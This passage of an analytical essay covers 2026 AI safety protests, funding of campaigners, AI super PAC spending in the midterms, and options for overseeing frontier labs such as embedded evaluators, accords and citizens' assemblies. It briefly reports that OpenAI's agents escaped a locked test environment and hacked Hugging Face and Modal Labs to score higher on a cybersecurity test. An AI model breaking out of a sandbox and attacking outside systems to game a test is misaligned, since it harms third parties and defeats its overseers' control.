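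Both men aimed their hunger strikes at a handful of executives and did not need a crowd. Trazzi was still appealing to executives when he organised marches under the name Stop the AI Race. The group's website makes a single demand, that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly promise to pause frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. The condition is meant to answer the companies' usual objection, that whoever stops first hands the lead to a rival, since no laboratory would have to pause until all had made the promise. The group points out that Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" in January 2026 when a Bloomberg journalist raised the idea of a collective pause.

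The demand does not specify who would check that the others had stopped, and it leaves the decision to the executives. If they all made the promise and kept it, AI development would halt, but the public would have had no more say in halting it than in starting it.

Nearly 200 people, by Trazzi's own count, marched from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI in San Francisco in March 2026. He called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. On 11 July he led a second march past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported just over 200, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. If the lower figure is right, turnout had hardly grown since March.

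By July the group wanted more than a promise from chief executives. It called for an international agreement, including China, to pause the training of more capable models while people kept using existing ones. The marchers' own complaints were broader and included rising rents, lost jobs and environmental damage. Aleesa Carbo, a student training as an AI safety researcher, told the Chronicle that demonstrations might not be enough on their own but could prompt people to contact their representatives.

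### A wider coalition

A more mixed crowd gathered in London a few weeks before Trazzi's first march. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI organised the event with Pull the Plug, a new British group. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. About 300 people attended at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day.

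PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, and one of them, Irina Tavera, also spoke about autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and said little about AI. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators complained that AI companies were copying their work to replace them. Many marchers brought up data centres and the water they use, partly because Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against British data centres that weekend, had backed the march.

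The marchers who were asked about Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon that week had not been following it, though the reporter had expected everybody to bring it up. Military use mattered more to people inside the companies. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that Google DeepMind staff in London were trying to form a union, partly to hold the company to their values. Alex Turner, a safety researcher there, resigned because Google had licensed its technology to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

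The London march ended with an assembly, where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups and the organisers welcomed disagreement. Few events campaigners have organised come closer to what Habermas meant by public debate, because everyone present could answer back. But the assembly advised nobody, and its members had all come to a protest against AI, so people who found the technology useful were unlikely to take part.

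American climate activists took a more confrontational approach. On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the front lobby of OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington. Police arrested 13 of them, according to the Sunrise Movement, a climate group of mostly young people. Sunrise had organised a training session beforehand with the Young Democratic Socialists and a group called QuitGPT. Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026) quotes a student organiser who feared for jobs after college and clean drinking water, and who said technology companies keep buying elections. Neither she nor Sunrise's director mentioned extinction.

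### The walkout of 20 October

Later that month a new organisation, Irreplaceable, tried to bring all these people together. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions founded the group, which launched in August. Its stated aims are "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", which mean letting ordinary Americans decide how and where people use AI, sharing the economic benefits, and preventing AI systems that pose existential risks. Only the third is what safety campaigners had been asking for since 2023.

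The organisation called a national walkout for 20 October, with the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists at least 18 partner organisations, including the trade union National Nurses United, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, Public Citizen, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. The list also includes Stop the AI Race and Evitable, which the AI researcher David Krueger founded, but most of the other partners had no history in AI safety.

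Organisers first planned for more than 100 colleges, but events took place in about 50 cities and campuses, according to KQED, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's headquarters. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at Purchase, a campus of the state university. If those two places were typical, the walkout involved a few thousand people at most. Irreplaceable invited comparison with the march of 12 June 1982 in New York, when around a million people demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons.

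Local organisers adapted the demand freely. In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association called for "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). John Henry Williams held the central Denver rally he organised outside the state's Public Utilities Commission, and told Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* that he wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres. At Florida A&M University, the Dream Defenders, a racial justice group, focused on surveillance, and a student complained about employers who let AI reject applicants, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Washington, FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* described the national demand as a freeze on data centre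 development, although the station gave Irreplaceable as its source.

### Back to extinction in November

Safety campaigners kept their own demand and held their own marches. On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to an AFP report in enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. They wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen the following week, to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, told AFP that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin, and people marched in New York the same day, according to zougla.gr's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026).

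PauseAI's British branch brought hundreds of people to a march in London in November. The marchers Yeni Şafak quoted were worried about extinction and loss of control, and none of them mentioned rents, illustrators or water. One distinguished that fear from his concerns about cyber security.

The demand had still changed since 2025 in a way that bears on the charge of depoliticisation. Trazzi first asked chief executives for a promise, but later asked governments for a treaty, which would be a public decision. In the United States, a treaty that binds the country would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The question had also reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. No such proposal had come up for a vote in the fight over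 SB 1047.

### Did the newcomers change the agenda?

Near the top of its page for the walkout, Irreplaceable quotes warnings from people who have worked at AI companies. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The page raises lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance further down. One interpretation is that the warnings make the movement urgent but most members join because of the other grievances, so the newcomers added numbers to a cause that experts had already defined.

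What people did on the day doesn't fit that reading well. The teachers, the Denver organisers and the Dream Defenders all used "freeze AI" as a heading for demands they already had. If they were lending support to AI safety, they did so on their own terms, and there were not many of them. The newcomers changed what the October walkout was about but had little effect on what Stop the AI Race and PauseAI demanded in November. The newcomers and the AI safety groups share an opponent and sometimes protest on the same day.

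This looks like the "capture" that Leicht warned against, but the safety campaigners seem to have lost little by it. They could still march for a treaty, and they had gained allies who would respond to them. Some of those allies had also moved closer to their views. In September Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, published a statement titled *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), in the same week that the heads of the companies began calling for a slowdown themselves.

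The largest movement against AI owed very little to any of these organisers. Common Dreams' *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement* counts 833 active local groups opposing data centres in 49 states, and says that they blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. They did it at zoning meetings and planning hearings, where residents can change a binding decision, something protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters have not yet done. Most of these residents were arguing about electricity bills, water and secret negotiations with developers. Their dispute is about AI, and it is practical in Habermas's sense because it concerns what a town owes to a company that wants its land and power, but it is very different from the question in the pause letter.

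### Who pays the safety campaigners

Protests cost little compared with bills, polls and research. Much of the money for that work comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it gave more than $5 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm later sponsored SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and commissioned the superintelligence poll, got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the institute digital coins that it valued at about $665 million.

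Neither organisation relies on members' subscriptions for its income. That makes them independent of the government and largely of the public, since no members can vote them out or cancel a standing order. They are less independent of the AI industry than donations of money made from Facebook and cryptocurrency suggest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a further wave of donations, worth as much as $40 billion a year, that depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Coefficient Giving already supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood is one of the non-profits that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

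Some of the money that pays people to criticise AI companies will be worth more if those companies do well. That ought to make it awkward for grantees to demand that the companies stop, but some do. A list of grants can't show whether donors influenced the groups they fund. Donors tend to choose groups that already agree with them, so their views would match whether or not the money changed anything.

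Climate money arrived later. The Climate Emergency Fund, which supports disruptive but non-violent protest, says that more than a third of its grants in 2026 have gone to groups campaigning on data centres and AI. It published the figure in the Common Dreams article about local opposition, which also says that the movement has almost no institutional funding. The fund wants other funders to join in, so it has a reason to stress this lack of funding, but it is also well placed to know about it.

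### The industry's war chest

HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry's network of political funds, says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The network includes super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One arm backs Democrats, another backs Republicans, and a non-profit called Build American AI runs issue advertisements without having to name its donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

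Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024 to punish unfriendly candidates and reward friendly ones, hoping that other legislators would adjust their positions in response. This is a nearly pure case of what Habermas calls social power, since the threat works whether or not anyone finds the industry's arguments convincing.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to it, on condition that none of the money goes to elections, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own. Amodei was therefore paying to defend state laws that another AI company's president was paying to weaken. Both networks promote AI, and neither wants a freeze.

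Most of the figures for what the two sides spent and achieved come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Dario Amodei ($1 million), other AI safety supporters |
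| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Race for New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Totals for AI super PAC spending depend on what people count. Stan cites the writer Molly White, whose tracker shows $79 million spent across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals are higher, probably because they include other spending, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Both figures are much smaller than the $166 million that Fairshake spent or the $445 million from Elon Musk.

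Much of the industry's money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing Sledge's analysis of federal filings, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer Sledge's request for comment.

### What the money bought in 2026

The biggest fight came in June, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future had set out to make an example of legislators like Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and he lost. But Public First, which backed him, had outspent the industry by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not reject regulation. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

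It also drove away some of Leading the Future's donors. Greg Brockman had planned to give another $25 million, but his employees protested, and he wrote in an internal message that the super PAC had become a distraction, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. Ron Conway, an investor and the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. The network reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

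It then largely avoided close contests. By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. Leading the Future could therefore have a bad year even though 41 of its 48 candidates won. Most of them were in safe seats and would have won anyway, and some had hardly any record on AI.

The exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. NDTV Profit reports that voters in 43 cities restricted data centres on the same day, while Stan counts defeats for data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who had championed Colorado's AI law, won seats in the House of Representatives.

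This is easy to over-interpret. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a Democratic wave across the country, and Republicans lost in many places where nobody had spent AI money. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But this was another prompted question, and it combined fears of extinction with local disputes over substations. In September the Democratic pollster David Shor had ranked AI 22nd among 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime. When Gallup asked an open question, hardly anyone named AI.

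The elections still show that AI had entered ordinary party politics, where the experts' warning was mixed with older resentments. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that technology titans were building bunkers while warning that their creation might cause human extinction. Pause campaigners want people to hear the warning about extinction, but the crowd may well have been cheering the remark about bunkers.

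Leading the Future's spending may also have gained it influence that election results don't measure. Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as its spokesman pointed out afterwards, so a lobby needs far fewer allies to block a law than to pass one. But money doesn't guarantee support. Byron Donalds, the Florida Republican who received the $2 million, came out in favour of the state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

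Public First's money raises the same worry from the other side. Representative Valerie Foushee held off a progressive challenger in her primary with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Common Dreams reports that The Lever, a news site, found that several members of the commission had received unusually large support from AI-linked donors. Foushee promises to demand transparency and accountability. But voters who want no frontier models, even safe ones, have little reason to think that either network's money will help them to be heard.

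### Is the panic manufactured?

In September, Eastman (2026) mocked a small march on OpenAI and Anthropic in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, whose title makes the charge that the panic is manufactured. Malone and Malone make a fuller version of the charge in *The Machine That Decides What You Know*. They describe "a surprisingly small and interconnected world" of billionaires, foundations and researchers, many connected through effective altruism, which they say paid for the field of AI safety, defined the threat and is now writing the rules.

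Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* offers the most concrete evidence. Irreplaceable advertised jobs for organisers at $2,000 a week. It names an education fund and an action fund, but no donors. Jeremy Ornstein, an Irreplaceable strategist who led the October rally outside OpenAI, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated at the center. KQED's account that climate activists and union leaders founded Irreplaceable may also be true, but it omits the connection to the center.

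Paying organisers does not make a protest fake. Trade unions do it, and so did the civil rights movement. A critic of Irreplaceable used the word "astroturf", which properly means a campaign whose sponsor supplies the opinions and uses the public for show. The walkout looked different, because people in Denver, Boston and Tallahassee changed the demand to suit themselves, which paid participants seldom do. The crowds were also very small, so if Irreplaceable spent its money to attract large ones, it did not succeed.

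People would probably be worried about AI without the campaign money. Most of the rise in concern that Pew measured came in 2023, three years before Irreplaceable existed. The sharpest recent jump followed events inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 100 million views on X within a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Shor's estimate that the importance of AI to voters rose as much in a single week that month as in the whole year before. Obsolete adds that if an astroturf campaign could produce such a response, the AI industry, which has far more to spend, would have a better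 image.

The Malones do have a point about the longer run. Philanthropists spent years paying for AI safety research when few universities or governments would, and that funding is one reason newspapers have worried experts to quote. Cancer experts also exist partly because somebody funded their work, and that has no bearing on whether smoking is dangerous. Funding can explain why people studied AI safety rather than, say, the effect of AI on wages. It cannot show that they got the answer wrong, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of who paid the investigators.

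Others suspect that AI companies talk up the danger, either to advertise how powerful their products are or to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Thezvi replies that companies pushing such a story would not discourage their employees from talking about it, and that the most worried employees would not have to resign in order to speak. This is a good argument against the idea that the fear is marketing, but a weaker one against the charge about rules, because a company can be sincerely afraid and also prefer regulation it already complies with. Anthropic's donations are compatible with both motives.

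The AI industry seems to have manufactured some of the panic. Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, had an agency offer influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the message that Chinese AI is a threat. The agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she wrote about the offer in WIRED. She and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, later linked the same group to two X accounts that posed as each other's opponents, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Two weeks before somebody attacked Sam Altman's property, "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, the industry was behind an account that could lead readers to believe AI safety campaigners were dangerous fanatics.

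Both sides thus withhold information from the people they want to persuade, though Lorenz and Johnston describe deception and Protos describes silence. The silence is still a problem because it invites the suspicion, which Leicht had warned about a year earlier, that the crowds are recruited. Irreplaceable could quickly dispel much of that suspicion by publishing a list of its donors.

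## Who would do the overseeing if the labs came under public oversight?

A freeze, a treaty or a safety law would need somebody with the authority to stop a company from building or releasing a model. An incident in July 2026 made it much more urgent to decide who that should be. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that on 21 July OpenAI revealed its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

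A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). The request doesn't specify who would decide when to use these tools.

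The candidates differ in how their members get the job, what they can see, what they can stop and whom they answer to. The table uses real or proposed examples. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SB 813 is a California bill about private certifiers.

| Who would say no | How members are chosen | What they may see | What they may stop | Whom they answer to |
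|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company (White House accord) | The company appoints its staff and directors | Everything | Any of its own models | Its board and shareholders |
| An evaluator inside the company (METR at Anthropic) | The company picks the organisation | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Nothing, but it may publish its findings | Its own board, and the terms it agreed with the company |
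| A licensed private certifier (SB 813) | The attorney general licenses organisations that apply | What developers show it to earn a certificate | Nothing, but it may refuse or withdraw the certificate | The attorney general |
| A government agency (CAISI) | The government hires officials | Models that companies volunteer before release | Nothing | The commerce secretary and the president |
| A legislature (a ban by statute) | Voters elect them | What witnesses tell them and what the law can compel | Anything within their territory | Voters and, on legal limits, the courts |
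| A citizens' assembly (Pull the Plug) | By lot | What organisers and witnesses present | Whatever the law allowed it to decide | Nobody, once it disbands |

METR and CAISI can examine a model closely before the public has heard of it, but neither can block its release. A legislature could ban the model but has to rely on others to learn what it does. At present only the company has both that knowledge and the authority to stop a release.

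### Leaving it to the companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised four layers of control. Technical controls would monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking anything. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board would receive their reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

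Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories also did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and has a large say in how the testing is done. The companies promised to meet regularly to set common standards, and in December they told the White House that they would hire their auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee to assess compliance is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

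Companies do sometimes restrain themselves. Sam Altman said that the July attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Firms also know their systems better than any outsider and can act within hours. But these decisions are private in the sense that matters to the charge of depoliticisation, because the public depends on the company to announce a pause and has no say in when it ends.

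The administration's answer is to hold companies legally responsible after they cause harm. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to coordinate federal policy. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Baker Botts reports that the force is considering how to apply existing liability law to AI companies and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them. Liability works well for harms that leave a defendant able to pay, but it would not work after the human extinction that some campaigners fear, because nobody would be left to sue.

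### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Amodei's September essay sets out a three-step plan. AI companies would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would have permanent access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to require it of other companies. Altman promised to do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

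On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that they have no access to model architecture because the company fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for its rivals.

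METR may publish what it finds about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can insist on redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Readers can therefore get an informed outsider's opinion of the redactions. This is an improvement on SB 1047, under which developers could have redacted their published safety protocols and only officials would have known what was missing.

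Anthropic agreed to these terms after some prompting. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's arrangement with METR was announced, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose the limits they place on access. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

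Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR looks able to meet that condition, since it announced on its blog in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A weakness that experts raised with Reuters is that the company under review chooses the reviewer. An evaluator that offends one laboratory may find it harder to gain access to another.

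Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticise the arrangement. He says large banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure. He prefers six people to none, but says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

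Even with a larger staff, METR would lack a bank examiner's legal authority. An examiner works for a public body that can fine a bank, restrict its business or take away its licence, under laws that a legislature passed. METR works for itself, and if its six researchers concluded that Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to release, they could write an alarming report but could not stop the release. According to Clubic, Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

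### Agencies and licensed auditors

The US government already examines some models before their release. In May 2026 CAISI signed voluntary agreements with several developers for early access, according to the accountancy firm EY, and in June Trump signed an order that provides for government review before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, and that the final order allows 30 days. Participation is still voluntary, so officials who find something alarming can do little more than ask the company to wait.

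Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI welcomed the June order and said that safety frameworks should develop through "democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". This principle is close to Habermas's pragmatistic model, in which experts and politicians question each other in front of the public. An elected president created the review, but Congress did not debate it, and the one change that outsiders can trace, from 90 days to 30, followed pressure from the companies under review.

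Clayton's force may give the government more to do. It is considering mandatory incident reporting, partly because Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The force has 120 days from early October to report to the president, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that it will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the force, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. His warning gives officials a reason to be careful about whose technical advice they take, but it applies equally to an accord that six companies signed.

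State legislators have tried to make private auditors answerable to the public. In its original form, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries or damage. Supporters thought that specialist bodies could update their standards much faster than a legislature, and that the legal protection would persuade companies to seek certification.

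The bill also shows how an audit can take a decision away from citizens. In an American injury case, a jury of citizens drawn by lot usually decides whether a company was careful enough, and its verdict is binding. If a certificate settles most of that question in advance, the certifier takes over part of the jury's job. Certifiers would also compete for clients, which could make them lenient. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies, paid by the issuers of securities, gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The bill's safeguard against such leniency was the attorney general's power to withdraw a licence.

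AB 1405 was a more modest bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee chair who tried to keep audits in SB 53. Under it, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. Auditors would gain no power to stop anything, but they would answer to someone other than their clients. Illinois legislators also considered outside auditing in SB 315.

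### A ban with two locks

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which came with the poll on superhuman AI, would write the power to refuse into law. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and there is "strong public buy-in". According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the left and right. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, not a temporary pause as in 2023.

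The 2025 statement's two conditions divide questions almost exactly as Habermas did. Scientists would judge whether anyone can build the machine safely, which is largely a technical matter, and the public would judge whether it wants the machine at all. The pause letter had left out workers who object even to a safe system that will do their jobs. Under the 2025 statement, scientific agreement would not be enough to overrule them. This is the strongest evidence in the field's own documents against the claim that safety advocates want experts to decide.

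The statement doesn't say who would decide whether either condition has been met. Scientists disagree about who counts as an expert on superintelligence, and many of those who know most about it work for the companies that want to build it. The public condition is even vaguer, since a global ban raises the question of whether Chinese or Nigerian buy-in counts. Legislatures would presumably have to decide, and governments would need a treaty. The procedure determines whether the public has a veto, so leaving it open matters, even though advocates could fairly answer that constitutions also begin with principles and settle procedures later.

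Amodei would give legislators a narrower task. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads these as a minimum and notes that Amodei opposes a broad override of state laws. Such a law would go well beyond SB 53 and would be a binding decision by an elected body.

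Public oversight would still leave out the question of whether to build AI at all. Amodei writes that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*", and he answers the first question himself. He thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build it first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A parliament might well accept these serious reasons, but the "we" that would decide to stop is a company. Thezvi objects that Amodei has to believe good practice can make the risks acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

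Amodei also doubts that politics can keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Their slowness is a good reason to leave details to an agency, but a weaker reason to leave out the public. Amodei recognises this in his September essay, where he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate.

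### Citizens drawn by lot

Pull the Plug, the British group that helped to organise the London march of February 2026, wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lot, adjusting the draw so that they resemble the population in age, sex, education and region. Members discuss the issue and question witnesses, much as in James Fishkin's deliberative polls, but they meet over several weekends and finish by writing recommendations together and voting on them. Transformer notes that climate and economic campaigners have often called for assemblies, rarely with much success, and doubts that assemblies would have much influence on AI where even basic regulation is missing.

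Ordinary people have already sat on several panels about AI, with mixed results. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute held two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 36 members in total. They asked the jurors whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing a stroke, but thought an explanation mattered more in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator drew on their answers in guidance it published with the institute in 2020, which tells organisations to fit explanations to the setting. The guidance was not law, though, and the regulator had chosen a question it could act on.

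Panels on larger questions had less effect. During the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data convened an 11-member People's Panel on AI, which attended public events around the summit. The panel called for citizens to have a central place in governing AI in Britain and for a global body that would include citizens. The government founded an AI safety institute staffed by specialists and gave citizens no standing role. In 2024 the Belgian government, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, invited 60 residents chosen by lot to spend three weekends on the future of AI in Europe. They welcomed the use of AI in fields such as health care but wanted people to keep the final say. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, while the panel was still meeting.

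Companies have also consulted the public, as Meta did with its forum on chatbots. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. The following year it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models. The participants influenced those models, but Anthropic chose which of their principles to use.

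No government has let a panel make a binding decision about AI. Assemblies on other subjects have come closer to having that power. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, parliament put the matter to a referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then immediately rejected three of them, and parliament weakened others. The Irish assembly succeeded because the whole electorate made the final decision, while the French one had to rely on the president's promise.

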